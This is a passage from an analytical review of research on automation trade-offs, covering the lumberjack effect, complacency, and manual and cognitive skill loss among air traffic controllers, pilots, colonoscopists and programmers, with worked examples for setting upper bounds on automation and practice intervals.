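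The individual averages are less secure. For return-to-manual performance, five experiments had negative values, three had values at or very near zero, and one had a positive value. Each experiment counted equally, whatever its size. The team also used one-tailed tests, which detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would double the *p* value for return-to-manual performance from .03 to about .06, just above the conventional limit of .05, and would raise the value for situation awareness to about .10. The workload result narrowly missed the limit even with a one-tailed test, and in two experiments people reported clearly more workload with more automation.

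There is also reason to expect the true effects to be stronger, because small experiments often miss real differences and the method then records a tie, which pulls the average towards zero. The team acknowledged this. The figure for situation awareness has a separate problem, because it combines direct questions about the situation with errors such as accepting wrong advice. A person who knows what state the system is in can still make such an error out of haste or misplaced trust.

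Even the strong result for routine performance needs some care because it includes comparisons with manual work. In the capsule experiment, all three aids beat manual control and the action aid beat the other two, which gives a tau of +.91, but much of that comes from having any aid at all. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022) raises a similar question, since it found that people identified targets less accurately by hand than with a system that acted when they consented or unless they vetoed it. Such results justify some automation but do not show that each further step brings another gain.

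The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments and experts at the simulated task in only three. The team found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but three experiments were unlikely to reveal such an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that models of this kind predict how operators perform in realistic work.

The telerobot experiment by David Kaber, Emrah Onal and Mica Endsley (2000) shows how much information the ranks leave out. It compared several ways for a person and a computer to share control of a telerobot, which is a robot operated from a distance. The meta-analysis gives taus of +.32 for routine performance, −.41 for return to manual, −.78 for workload and −.63 for situation awareness. It cites this experiment and the capsule study as the strongest examples of the trade-off, although this experiment's gain in routine performance is below the average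 of all the experiments.

The tau of −.63 for situation awareness is compatible with very different upper bounds. Five levels of automation would produce this value if people at the highest level were less aware than people at the other four, and those four did not differ. A designer could then go up to the fourth level without any measurable loss. Tau would also be −.63 if people at the lowest level were more aware than people at the other four, and those four did not differ, but then the whole loss would occur between the first and second levels.

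### Is there a boundary before decisions?

One result in the meta-analysis seems to give designers a definite upper limit. The paper separately analysed six experiments that compared aids for acquiring or analysing information with aids for choosing or carrying out actions. The average tau in these experiments was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, so both halves of the trade-off were stronger than in the full set. The paper concluded that the risk rises most when automation moves from information analysis to decision selection.

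They had a plausible explanation based on the generation effect, which is that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. A controller who has been working out her own solutions should therefore know the traffic better when the computer stops than one who received the computer's solutions.

The −.90 is far weaker evidence than it appears. Only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance at all. One is the capsule experiment, with a tau of −.82. The other, with a tau of −1, is a 2011 experiment on sleep loss by the same three researchers. The average of the two is −.91, which accounts for the published figure apart from a small difference in rounding. The other seven experiments that measured return-to-manual performance average about −.17, so the contrast is large, but it depends on two studies from one research group. (The published +.68 is also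 hard to reproduce, since the six routine values in the table average +.74. This difference does not affect the argument.)

The capsule experiment also does not support a boundary at that point. The diagnosis aid and the advice aid were on opposite sides of it, yet students with either aid did better by hand at the end than at the start. The loss appeared only with the action aid, one stage later. Without this experiment, the claim about return to manual control depends on a single study. A tau of −1 adds little precision, because in an experiment that compares only two aids, one significant difference, however small, is enough to produce it.

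The navigation experiment is a further difficulty. Its tau for return-to-manual performance was −.84, about as low as in the capsule study, yet the meta-analysis does not include it among the experiments that crossed the boundary. Substantial losses can therefore occur between levels on the same side of the boundary.

Experiments in which aids gave wrong advice provide better support. The icing and military command experiments both compared information aids with decision aids, and in both, the decision aids did more harm when they were wrong. Neither result contributed to the −.90, which covers only complete breakdowns. The meta-analysis used data on routine performance from both experiments and on workload from the military one, so its figures leave out the findings most relevant to the boundary.

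Other evidence suggests an upper bound one stage later, between choosing an action and carrying it out. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), people in a pilot's role tracked a course, monitored a display and attacked targets. Only the targeting was ever automated. In one condition the computer located and identified the target and released the weapon, and in another it left the release to the participant. Participants who released the weapon themselves responded faster on the monitoring task, so full automation of the targeting slowed performance on another task even when nothing had failed. This result fits the National Research Council panel's older advice that controllers should carry out suggested solutions themselves.

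The meta-analysis cautiously recommends keeping people involved to some extent in both selecting and implementing actions where return to manual control is a serious concern. This advice is reasonable even if the boundary is less sharp than the −.90 suggests. Designers should still test the automation of selection and implementation separately, because the data do not show which does more harm in a given task.

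### A larger test in simulated air traffic control

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, ran a much larger experiment than those described so far, assigning 204 students to one of two aids for detecting conflicts between aircraft. The lower-degree aid highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student judged which pairs would come within five nautical miles of each other. The higher-degree aid resolved conflicts automatically by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet, and recorded the change in a log.

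Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios with 30 conflicts in all. Both aids handled 24 of these correctly and missed the same six. The aids kept running and the display still showed the automation as active, so students had to discover each missed conflict themselves. Returning to manual control here includes noticing the failure, whereas students in the capsule experiment knew that their aid was gone.

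Students with the higher-degree aid took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to resolve the conflicts that the aid had missed. The difference was just under half a standard deviation, usually considered a small to medium effect. However, they did not miss significantly more of these conflicts. They trusted their aid more than the other group did and reported slightly less workload, though the workload difference was not quite significant.

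This is good evidence that more automation slows people down after a failure, at least among students. It covers only half of the lumberjack effect, because Griffiths and colleagues did not measure routine conflict detection. They also did not measure situation awareness. The experiment can't settle where the boundary lies, because it went straight from highlighting aircraft to acting without approval. The delay could have arisen when the computer began to choose the solution, when it began to send it, or when it no longer needed approval.

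Griffiths and colleagues also tested whether they could predict a poor response before the failure happened. Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. A student was 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point her workload rose above her own average, and 1.40 times less likely for each point her fatigue did. Students were more likely to resolve the conflict when their trust was higher than usual, perhaps because they trusted the aid more once they had learned what it would and would not catch.

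These relationships did not differ measurably between the two aids, so there is no evidence here that a tired controller would gain more than a rested one from a lower degree of automation. The findings suggest that tests on rested participants with light workloads may set the upper bound too high for a busy night shift. But the predictions are still unstable. *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), the team's earlier experiment with the higher-degree aid, found that people responded more slowly as their trust rose and, if they were not very tired, faster as their fatigue rose. Neither effect appeared again in 2025.

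### From a slope to a bound

Manzey and colleagues concluded from the capsule experiment that medium automation, such as their advice aid, was a sort of compromise between benefits and drawbacks. Two years later the meta-analysis, which Manzey co-authored, rejected "medium is best" as a general rule. If each step up in automation improves routine performance but also increases the risk after a failure, a medium level brings a medium amount of both, and whether that is a good trade-off depends on the job.

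The capsule data give only modest support to the compromise. Students were no faster with the advice aid than with the diagnosis aid and did not keep the oxygen significantly steadier, so they gained little from the additional automation, though they also lost nothing measurable.

When performance declines steadily as automation rises, setting an upper bound requires deciding how much loss is acceptable. Let *L*(*l*) be the loss in return-to-manual performance at level *l*, such as the extra seconds a controller needs compared with someone who has worked by hand all along, and let *D* be the largest loss the designer will tolerate. If losses never shrink as automation rises, the upper bound is the highest level with *L*(*l*) ≤ *D*. Experiments can measure *L*, but the designer must set *D* based on how much time a failure leaves to respond and how bad a late response would be.

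The following table uses invented delays for two conflict tools.

| Level | Extra seconds with tool A | Extra seconds with tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 6 | 20 | 60 |

If the designer can tolerate four extra seconds, the upper bound is level 3 for tool A and level 5 for tool B. If the designer can tolerate 25, the bound rises to level 6 for A and stays at 5 for B. But both tools have a tau of −1 if all the differences are significant, because delay increases with every level for both. Tau depends only on the order of the delays, not their sizes, so it doesn't show that B's delay barely increases up to level 5 and then becomes dangerous.

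The shape of the curve matters a great deal to a designer. The meta-analysis describes a hypothetical case in which the harm from failures stays flat up to a high degree of automation and then rises. A designer could then automate up to the bend and gain most of the benefit with almost no added harm. The meta-analysis does not establish whether real curves look like this, and its rank data could not show how far the trade-off was linear.

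Losses may not always grow as automation increases. Bernd Lorenz and colleagues (2002) tested three aids in an earlier version of the capsule simulation. Manzey and colleagues report that after a complete failure, people whose aid acted unless they vetoed it did better than people whose aid only recommended actions. Yet the meta-analysis gives the experiment a tau of −.33 for return to manual. Both can be true only if people did best with the least automated aid and worst with the middle one. Manzey and colleagues warned that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the experiment hard to interpret. If the dip is real, though, a designer who stopped after finding the middle aid unacceptable would never learn that the most automated aid was better.

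For this reason, measurements in seconds, errors or metres are more useful than correlations for setting a bound. For example, an aircraft flying at 510 knots, a typical speed in the simulation by Griffiths and colleagues, covers about 1.7 nautical miles during the 12.1-second delay they found. That is roughly a third of the separation that the students had to maintain. If controllers normally have several minutes to deal with a missed conflict, the delay uses little of that time and the higher-degree aid may still be acceptable. If they have only half a minute, the delay uses 40% of it, and the upper bound probably lies below that aid.

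## What long use does to monitoring and skill

Students in the capsule experiment used their aids for two hours, and those in the large air traffic control experiment for an hour and a half. A controller may work with the same tool for ten years. Complacency and skill degradation both build up over such periods because the automation works well. With each correct result, she has more reason not to check the next, and she misses practice at the tasks the tool does for her.

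Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, gives three reasons people respond poorly when automation fails: they do not notice the failure, do not understand it, or no longer have the manual skill to deal with it. People can stop noticing failures within an afternoon in a laboratory, but an experienced controller will not forget how to solve a conflict in that time.

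Short experiments also make failures far too common. The aids that Griffiths and colleagues tested missed 6 conflicts out of 30. If a real tool missed one in 1,000, about 97% of 30-conflict sessions would contain no failure. Experimenters therefore have to make the automation fail unrealistically often, or have it fail only once, at the end. Wickens describes an experiment of the second kind, in which people steered a simulated robotic arm. They practiced for several hours with faultless automation before it received wrong coordinates and directed the arm into a table. People whose autopilot followed the wrong path did worse than people who had only a guidance line and steered themselves. This design imitates long use better, but it yields only one observation per person, because a second failure would no longer be a surprise.

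### Why people stop checking

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Across two experiments, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main condition, they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

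For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with variable reliability. But when watching the systems was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently with either pattern of reliability. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because they were busy with something else.

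In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey made this the basis of a general account that explains complacency by where people direct their attention. When several tasks compete, people shift their attention from the task a machine seems to be handling to the tasks that depend on them. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that this happens to experts as well as novices, so it would be wrong to blame laziness or inexperience.

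A simple rule shows how such a shift could grow with exposure. Suppose that a controller checks a result only if

*p* × *H* > *c*,

where *p* is her estimate of the chance that the result is wrong, *H* is the harm if she lets an error through, and *c* is the value of what she could do with the time instead. After *n* correct results and no errors, a standard estimate of *p* is 1/(*n* + 2). It is 1/20 after 18 correct results and about 1/1,000 after a thousand, so at some point she stops checking. She stops sooner when other work is waiting, because *c* is then higher. If she has nothing else to do, *c* is close to zero and she goes on checking.

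The rule also fits the second experiment in the capsule paper, in which Manzey and colleagues found that a failure of the aid changed people's behaviour more than a run of good results did. After 18 correct results, one more lowers *p* from 1/20 to 1/21, but one error nearly doubles it, to 2/21. However, the rule wrongly predicts that the participants in 1993 who had a routine with constantly low reliability would watch it closely.

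Manzey and colleagues report that in two earlier experiments with the capsule simulation, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of these people had not checked it properly. People relied on the aid more heavily if they had never seen it fail during training. This suggests that designers can reduce complacency somewhat, without changing the level of automation, by letting people experience failures before they start work.

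But more checking will not catch every error. Manzey and colleagues found that some people discounted the contradictory readings they looked at, and others looked at them without taking them in. Requiring a controller to open a window with the raw data before she can approve a turn therefore does not ensure that she will take in the data or give it enough weight.

### When one aid backs up another

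A designer might add a simpler aid to help the controller notice when the more powerful one fails. An experiment published in 2025 tested this idea with 192 participants in simulated air traffic control. As in the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, the lower-degree aid highlighted possible conflicts and the higher-degree aid resolved them. Participants had one aid or both, and each experienced a single failure. The table compares three groups with the participants who had only the higher-degree aid.

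| Aids provided | What failed | Share of participants who missed the failure, compared with the higher-degree aid alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Only the higher-degree aid | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both | Both aids | 15 points higher |
| Lower-degree only | The lower-degree aid | 42 points higher |

When the highlighting still worked, it was a safeguard, and participants also noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner. But when the highlighting failed as well, participants did worse than if they had never had it, apparently because they had come to rely on it to know where to look.

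The last row does not fit the lumberjack effect well, since the less automated aid led to far more missed failures than the more automated one. Griffiths and colleagues found no such difference, perhaps because their students met several failures each and knew after the first or second that the aid could miss things. In the newer experiment, the failure surprised everyone. The experiment did not vary how long people used the aids before the failure, so it cannot show how the effect grows with time. But it undermines the assumption that a designer worried about complacency can simply choose an aid at an earlier stage. An aid that directs attention can do a lot of harm when it fails, because people may not look anywhere else.

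A display of the raw data may be a safer backup than a second aid that makes its own judgements. Wickens reports an experiment with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. They used a tool that recommended solutions to conflicts, and after several blocks without an error it recommended a manoeuvre that would have created a new conflict. Half of them also had a side view of the traffic that showed the aircraft's heights. This display greatly reduced the harm done by the first failure and slightly improved performance when the tool was right. Both halves had the same level of decision automation, so the upper bound can depend on what else is on the screen.

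### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Skill degradation takes longer to study, and researchers have mostly had to test people who have already worked with automation for years. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft's progress along it.

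The experimenters tested hand-eye skills by having 16 pilots fly with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), and then by hand using only the basic instruments. Only 2 of the pilots said they ever practised flying with the basic instruments alone, but the group as a whole did it fairly well. During the arrival, they strayed from an assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, and the differences between conditions in this phase were not significant.

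The only significant difference in hand flying came when pilots broke off a landing and climbed away. They missed the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions with the flight director and 2 of 32 without it. Partial automation was therefore worse than none in a hurried phase of flight, and practice with the flight director may also fail to maintain the more basic skill of flying without it.

Cognitive skills held up less well. The experimenters had 16 pilots navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer. All had learned to do this in training but no longer practised it.

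| Navigation task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keeping to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to break off the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without any of these errors. The pilots could still operate the equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next, which the computer normally did for them.

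The pilots also had difficulty with faulty instruments. The experimenters secretly disabled the system that warns of such faults, then introduced three faults. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what. With a faulty altimeter, 12 of the 16 strayed from their altitude. When all the airspeed indications were false, 15 followed them until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times before they solved the problem.

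Casner and colleagues attribute these results to a loss of cognitive skills through disuse. The main weakness of this interpretation is that they had no earlier measurements of the same pilots and no comparison group who had spent their careers flying less automated aircraft. Some of the errors may be ones that pilots have always made. Older research supports the general pattern. In a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and two colleagues, newly trained pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their hand-eye skills but lost much of their cognitive skills. But those pilots had no practice of any kind, whereas airline pilots at least watch the computer navigate.

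Following the computer's progress may help pilots maintain their navigation skill. The experimenters asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and pilots whose thoughts strayed from the flight more often made more navigation errors (*r* = .56). If monitoring does maintain skill, complacency can lead to skill degradation, because a pilot who stops monitoring also loses the practice it provides. But with 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about .09 to .83, and the correlation could instead arise because easily distracted pilots navigate badly whatever automation they have used.

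This pattern complicates what the short experiments suggested about stages. Manual control suffered in the capsule experiment but lasted among the pilots, whose greater problems were with navigation and diagnosis. This is probably because the pilots had learned to fly by hand over many years, while the students had learned to control the oxygen that same week or day. Automating the action may therefore harm well-practised manual skills less than a laboratory experiment implies. Casner and colleagues caution that this may not hold for future pilots if their training includes less hand flying.

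### Colonoscopy without the computer

A colonoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious spots on the screen during the search. Under the 2000 scheme, this is automation of the early stages, because the doctor still decides what each spot is and what to do about it.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use such a system routinely. They counted only colonoscopies performed without the system, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 of these. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The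 fall remained after adjustment for other factors.

The outcome matters to patients, unlike most laboratory measures. The main weakness is that nobody assigned patients or periods at random. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the fall could reflect the season, a trend over time, or a change in which patients had a colonoscopy without the system. The interval is also somewhat too narrow because it is calculated as if the 1,443 procedures were independent, although only 19 doctors performed them and some may have changed much more than others.

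The most direct reply is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked without the AI system, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

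| Doctors | Before | With the system | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the system was removed than before it was introduced, but the results don't rule out a fairly large decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval on the odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. The evidence on the inexperienced doctors is weaker still, because some of them performed fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase. Everyone also went through the phases in the same order, so improvement from growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

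Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors alternated between colonoscopies with and without the system, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The system might temporarily change how carefully doctors look, an effect that wears off once they stop using it. In that case, the Polish study measured a habit formed in aided work that carried over to unaided work, which is closer to complacency than to a loss of skill in the strict sense.

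Another possible explanation is that the Norwegian doctors relied less on the system. It did not help the experienced ones find more polyps even while it was running, and Pedersen and colleagues think these doctors may have disliked it and made little use of it. People who ignore an aid have no reason to lose the skill it replaces. Settling the question would require knowing how much the Polish doctors relied on their system.

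Okumura and colleagues (2026) also found no decline. According to Pedersen and colleagues' summary of that study, detection without the system held steady over the three years after its introduction, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. Pedersen and colleagues note that so long a period makes it hard to separate the system's effect from ordinary learning. Together, the three studies make a large and lasting loss seem unlikely, but they do not rule out that doctors look less carefully on days when the system is off.

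### Skills that people never acquire

Pilots and experienced colonoscopists had the skill before the automation arrived, but someone who learns a job with the automation already in place may never acquire the skill. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) notes that medical educators call this "never-skilling". To show that a person has lost a skill, researchers have to measure the same person before and after. That measurement can miss never-skilling, because a trainee may improve and still be far behind people who learned without the machine, so researchers have to compare her with them.

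The capsule experiment does not separate these, since the students with the action aid did worse mostly because they had learned less.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, directly tested how people learn a skill in a randomised experiment published by the AI company Anthropic. According to InfoQ (2026), the participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They all completed two programming tasks, some with an AI assistant and the others by hand, and then took a quiz on what they had learned.

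The engineers with the assistant scored 17% lower and were not significantly faster. Their scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used it. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%.

Random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence of cause and effect than the pilot or colonoscopy studies. But it covers only the first encounter with a new tool, so it does not show whether engineers with the assistant would catch up over the following months. The comparison between ways of using the assistant is weaker evidence because the engineers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questioned whether the experiment proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as many readers concluded. The experiment does not show that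 anyone got worse at something they could already do.

Observational studies point in a similar direction. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, first alone, then with the option of AI help, and then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, 11% fewer than the 3.86 solved by those who had not. But people who ask for help may be weaker to begin with, so the raw difference does not show that the help held them back. Their speed with help also overstated what they could do without it, so an employer who set limits on automation after seeing only the aided work would have no sign of a problem.

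*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records looked more like AI-assisted work improved more slowly, except those on elite competition teams. The paper suggests that the elite competitors used AI to supplement their practice while others used it as a substitute, but this is also inferred from records, not tested in an experiment.

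Automation does not always stop people from learning. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors were no worse after working with the detection system. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, concluded that trainees who learned with such a system later performed better on their own, but their study was retrospective and included only six doctors. The contrast with programming may arise because the detection system leaves the trainee to handle the instrument and examine the bowel, and immediately shows her what she has overlooked, whereas an assistant that writes the code does what the engineer is supposed to be learning to do.

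Teaching experiments give this explanation some support. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* describes a trial in which students learned more, and in less time, from an AI tutor than in an active classroom. The tutor's designers had made sure students did the reasoning themselves. But in a two-year trial of another tutor that coached students without giving answers, the gains were small and no greater than those from ordinary practice software. The same paper finds that, apart from one experiment in secondary schools, no sufficiently large randomised trial has compared the two kinds of assistant by what people can later do unaided.

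### Limiting the time instead of the level

None of these studies of skill compares two levels of automation over months or years. The Polish study compares one aid with none, and the pilots had all used much the same equipment. These studies therefore cannot show that level 5 is acceptable and level 6 is not. The Polish system only marks spots on a screen, so there is hardly a lower level of automation to choose instead.

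We can use the findings to limit how long people go without doing the task themselves. Let *L*(*l*, *t*) be the loss in unaided performance at level *l*, *t* weeks after the last manual practice, and let *D* be the tolerable loss, as before. Each level then has a longest interval between practice sessions that keeps the loss within *D*. This rules out a level only if the organisation cannot provide practice that often.

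In a simple version, the loss grows by *g* each week and a practice session removes a share *r* of whatever has accumulated. After many sessions, the loss just before each one settles at *g* × *t*/*r*. To keep it within *D*, the interval must satisfy

*t* ≤ *r* × *D*/*g*.

The table uses invented figures for the extra time a controller needs to solve a conflict by hand, with a tolerance of 12 seconds.

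| Level | Extra seconds per week without practice | Longest interval if practice restores the skill fully | Longest interval if it restores half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 24 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 5 | 1 | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 6 | 2 | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |

If the controllers can have a simulator session every eight weeks, the upper bound is level 5 when practice restores all the lost skill and level 4 when it restores half. With a session every four weeks, the bound rises to level 6 for full restoration and level 5 for half. If practice restores nothing, the loss keeps growing and no interval is short enough. Real forgetting probably slows over time, so these straight lines would overstate the loss after long gaps, but the bound would still depend on *r*.

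Aviation already has limits of this kind. As Casner and colleagues explain, American rules let pilots go almost two years without flying before they lose the right to fly alone by sight. The limit is six months for instrument flight, which demands more of the cognitive skills that fade quickly. But a pilot who flies every week with the computer navigating may satisfy these rules without ever practising navigation, so a useful requirement would have to specify the skill as well as the hours in the air.

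Practice is an obvious remedy, but there is less evidence than one would expect that it works, and so that *r* is well above zero. Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice of cognitive skills and cite evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain them. But in their data, the seven pilots who at least sometimes practised recognising puzzling instrument readings did no better with any of the three faults than the nine who did not. One explanation they suggest is that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which does little to prepare pilots for others. The comparison could also easily have missed a benefit, because it included only 16 pilots and relied on their own reports of how much they practised.

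After the detection system arrived, the 19 doctors in the Polish study still performed 648 colonoscopies without it in three months, about 11 per doctor per month. If the system really caused the fall in detection, this much unaided work did not prevent it. A rule that reserves some cases for manual work may therefore not be enough unless the doctors also learn what they missed in those cases. If instead the Norwegian explanation is right and the effect disappears when the system is removed, a continuous period without it might work better than alternating from one patient to the next.

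Time limits make less sense for complacency, which appeared after about 20 minutes in the 1993 study, because no control room could keep each spell of automated work shorter than that. The result for people with a single task suggests reducing operators' other work when a failure would be most dangerous, or giving the monitoring to a colleague with no other tasks. However, a person who watches a reliable machine for a whole shift may lose concentration for other reasons. Training that includes failures has better experimental support than either option, at least over a few hours.

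For people who are still learning, a designer can delay the automation instead of lowering its level. A trainee controller might have to solve conflicts by hand to a set standard before she gets a tool that proposes solutions. The programming experiment supports delaying tools that do the work being taught, but the colonoscopy results give little reason to delay tools that only point things out. In either case, the organisation has to test trainees without the tool, because their work with it will not show what they have failed to learn.

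A designer who justifies a high level of automation by requiring practice should therefore test whether the practice works. This would be feasible in colonoscopy, where researchers could randomly assign doctors to different practice schedules and compare their detection rates without the computer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the Polish one, the trial would need a little over 800 unaided colonoscopies per schedule, and more if doctors differed widely in how they responded. The Norwegian team collected data on over 3,000 unaided colonoscopies from 13 doctors.

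## Tests with professional operators in realistic simulators

Most experiments behind the upper bound used students who had learned a simplified task within hours or days. A licensed operator in a nuclear control room has trained for years, works in a crew, and follows written procedures for what to check and in which order. She might easily recover from a failure that a student could not handle, so an upper bound taken from student experiments could rule out automation that professionals can use safely. The bound could also be too high, because a real plant can confuse people in ways that a simple simulation cannot.

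### A stuck valve in a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room and the plant's behaviour. The article came out online in 2019, but their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe what appears to be this experiment and date it to 2002.

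Eight crews worked with a computerised procedure system, which helps operators through the steps of a written procedure. Each crew worked once by hand and once with each of three degrees of automation. The experimenters randomly assigned four variants of the scenario to the four conditions.

In the first half hour, the crew did a periodic test of the pressure relief system, opening and closing 16 pilot valves and checking that the relief valves they control had all closed. One relief valve stayed open, and the crew could stop the flow only by closing a second valve, the block valve. Later, a disturbance such as a leak or a pump failure activated the relief system, and finally an automatic reactor shutdown opened the relief valves again. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant. This was difficult, and some crews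 never solved the problem.

| Measure | With more automation | Does it fit the lumberjack effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Response time after the valve failure | No significant difference | No |
| Task performance after the valve failure | No significant difference | No |
| Workload | No significant difference | No |
| Situation awareness | Better | No, the opposite |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | Worse | Yes |
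| Operators' ratings of difficulty with the procedure | More difficulty | Yes |

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". If they are right, the student experiments give control room designers no reason to set an upper limit on automation.

### How much of the result survives

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in the same issue with five objections, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of the four had also written the 2014 meta-analysis, so they were defending their own work.

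Their simplest objection is that the experiment didn't measure routine performance. The lumberjack effect is a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails, so an experiment has to measure both to find it. The objection is correct, but it matters little for the upper bound, which depends only on performance when automation fails.

To measure awareness, the experimenters asked operators at the end of each scenario to rate how important various process parameters had been, then counted how often the operators agreed with process experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that such ratings partly reflect general knowledge of the plant, and that an operator can know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open.

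General knowledge cannot easily explain the result, because every crew worked in all four conditions. An operator's general knowledge of the plant would be about the same in each condition, so it would make her four scores more alike and tend to hide an effect of automation. The second half of the objection is stronger, because taking over from automation requires knowing the current state of the plant, which the ratings did not test. Operators also gave the ratings after the scenario was over, when they might have worked out what had confused them during it. The result is therefore weak evidence that automation improved the kind of awareness that matters in a failure.

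Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews were enough to reveal a difference in performance. A comparison of two conditions with eight crews has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences. If the average is half a standard deviation, the chance is less than 25%.

Suppose that crews take 2 seconds longer on average with an aid, and that the standard deviation of the differences is 15 seconds. With eight crews, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +14 seconds. The difference is far from significant, but a designer who can tolerate only 12 extra seconds cannot conclude that the aid is acceptable. With 32 crews and the same average and spread, the interval would run from about −3 to +7 seconds, and the designer could conclude that it is. A test shows that a level lies below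 the upper bound only if the whole interval for the loss lies below the tolerable loss *D*.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Harder They Fall*, stood by their sceptical conclusions. They added equivalent data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, which raised the statistical power to .94. They still found no effect of automation on response time (*p* = .78) or task performance (*p* = .70). Power is calculated for an effect of an assumed size, so the analysis makes a large loss unlikely but does not exclude every loss that would matter in a nuclear plant.

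The operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect, and Wickens and colleagues argued that Jamieson and Skraaning gave them too little weight. The statistics on Jamieson and Skraaning's slides support this complaint. From the test statistic *F* one can calculate partial eta squared, the share of variation that the conditions account for once other known sources of variation are set aside:

η² = *k* × *F* / (*k* × *F* + *m*),

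where *k* and *m* are the two degrees of freedom, here 3 and 63. This gives .41 for cooperation with the automation (*F* = 14.69), .20 for difficulty with the procedure (*F* = 5.12) and .11 for situation awareness (*F* = 2.68). The slides give .30 for awareness, but that figure comes from a narrower test that looked only for a steady rise across the four conditions. On the same test, the ratings that fit the model show larger effects than the awareness result that contradicts it.

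However, the ratings don't measure performance, and these crews did no measurably worse with the system. Operators may dislike a system because it is new to them. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the analysis also treated about 22 operators as independent cases, although they worked in only eight crews. Operators who have just handled the same fault together probably judge it similarly, so both the ratings and the awareness result are less certain than their *p* values suggest.

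The claim that the experiment gave the model no support is wrong, because the ratings gave it some. Given those ratings and the small number of crews, "little to offer designers" is also too strong a conclusion. Wickens and colleagues did not show that the effect occurs among professionals, and they acknowledged that this question remains open.

### What counts as a failure

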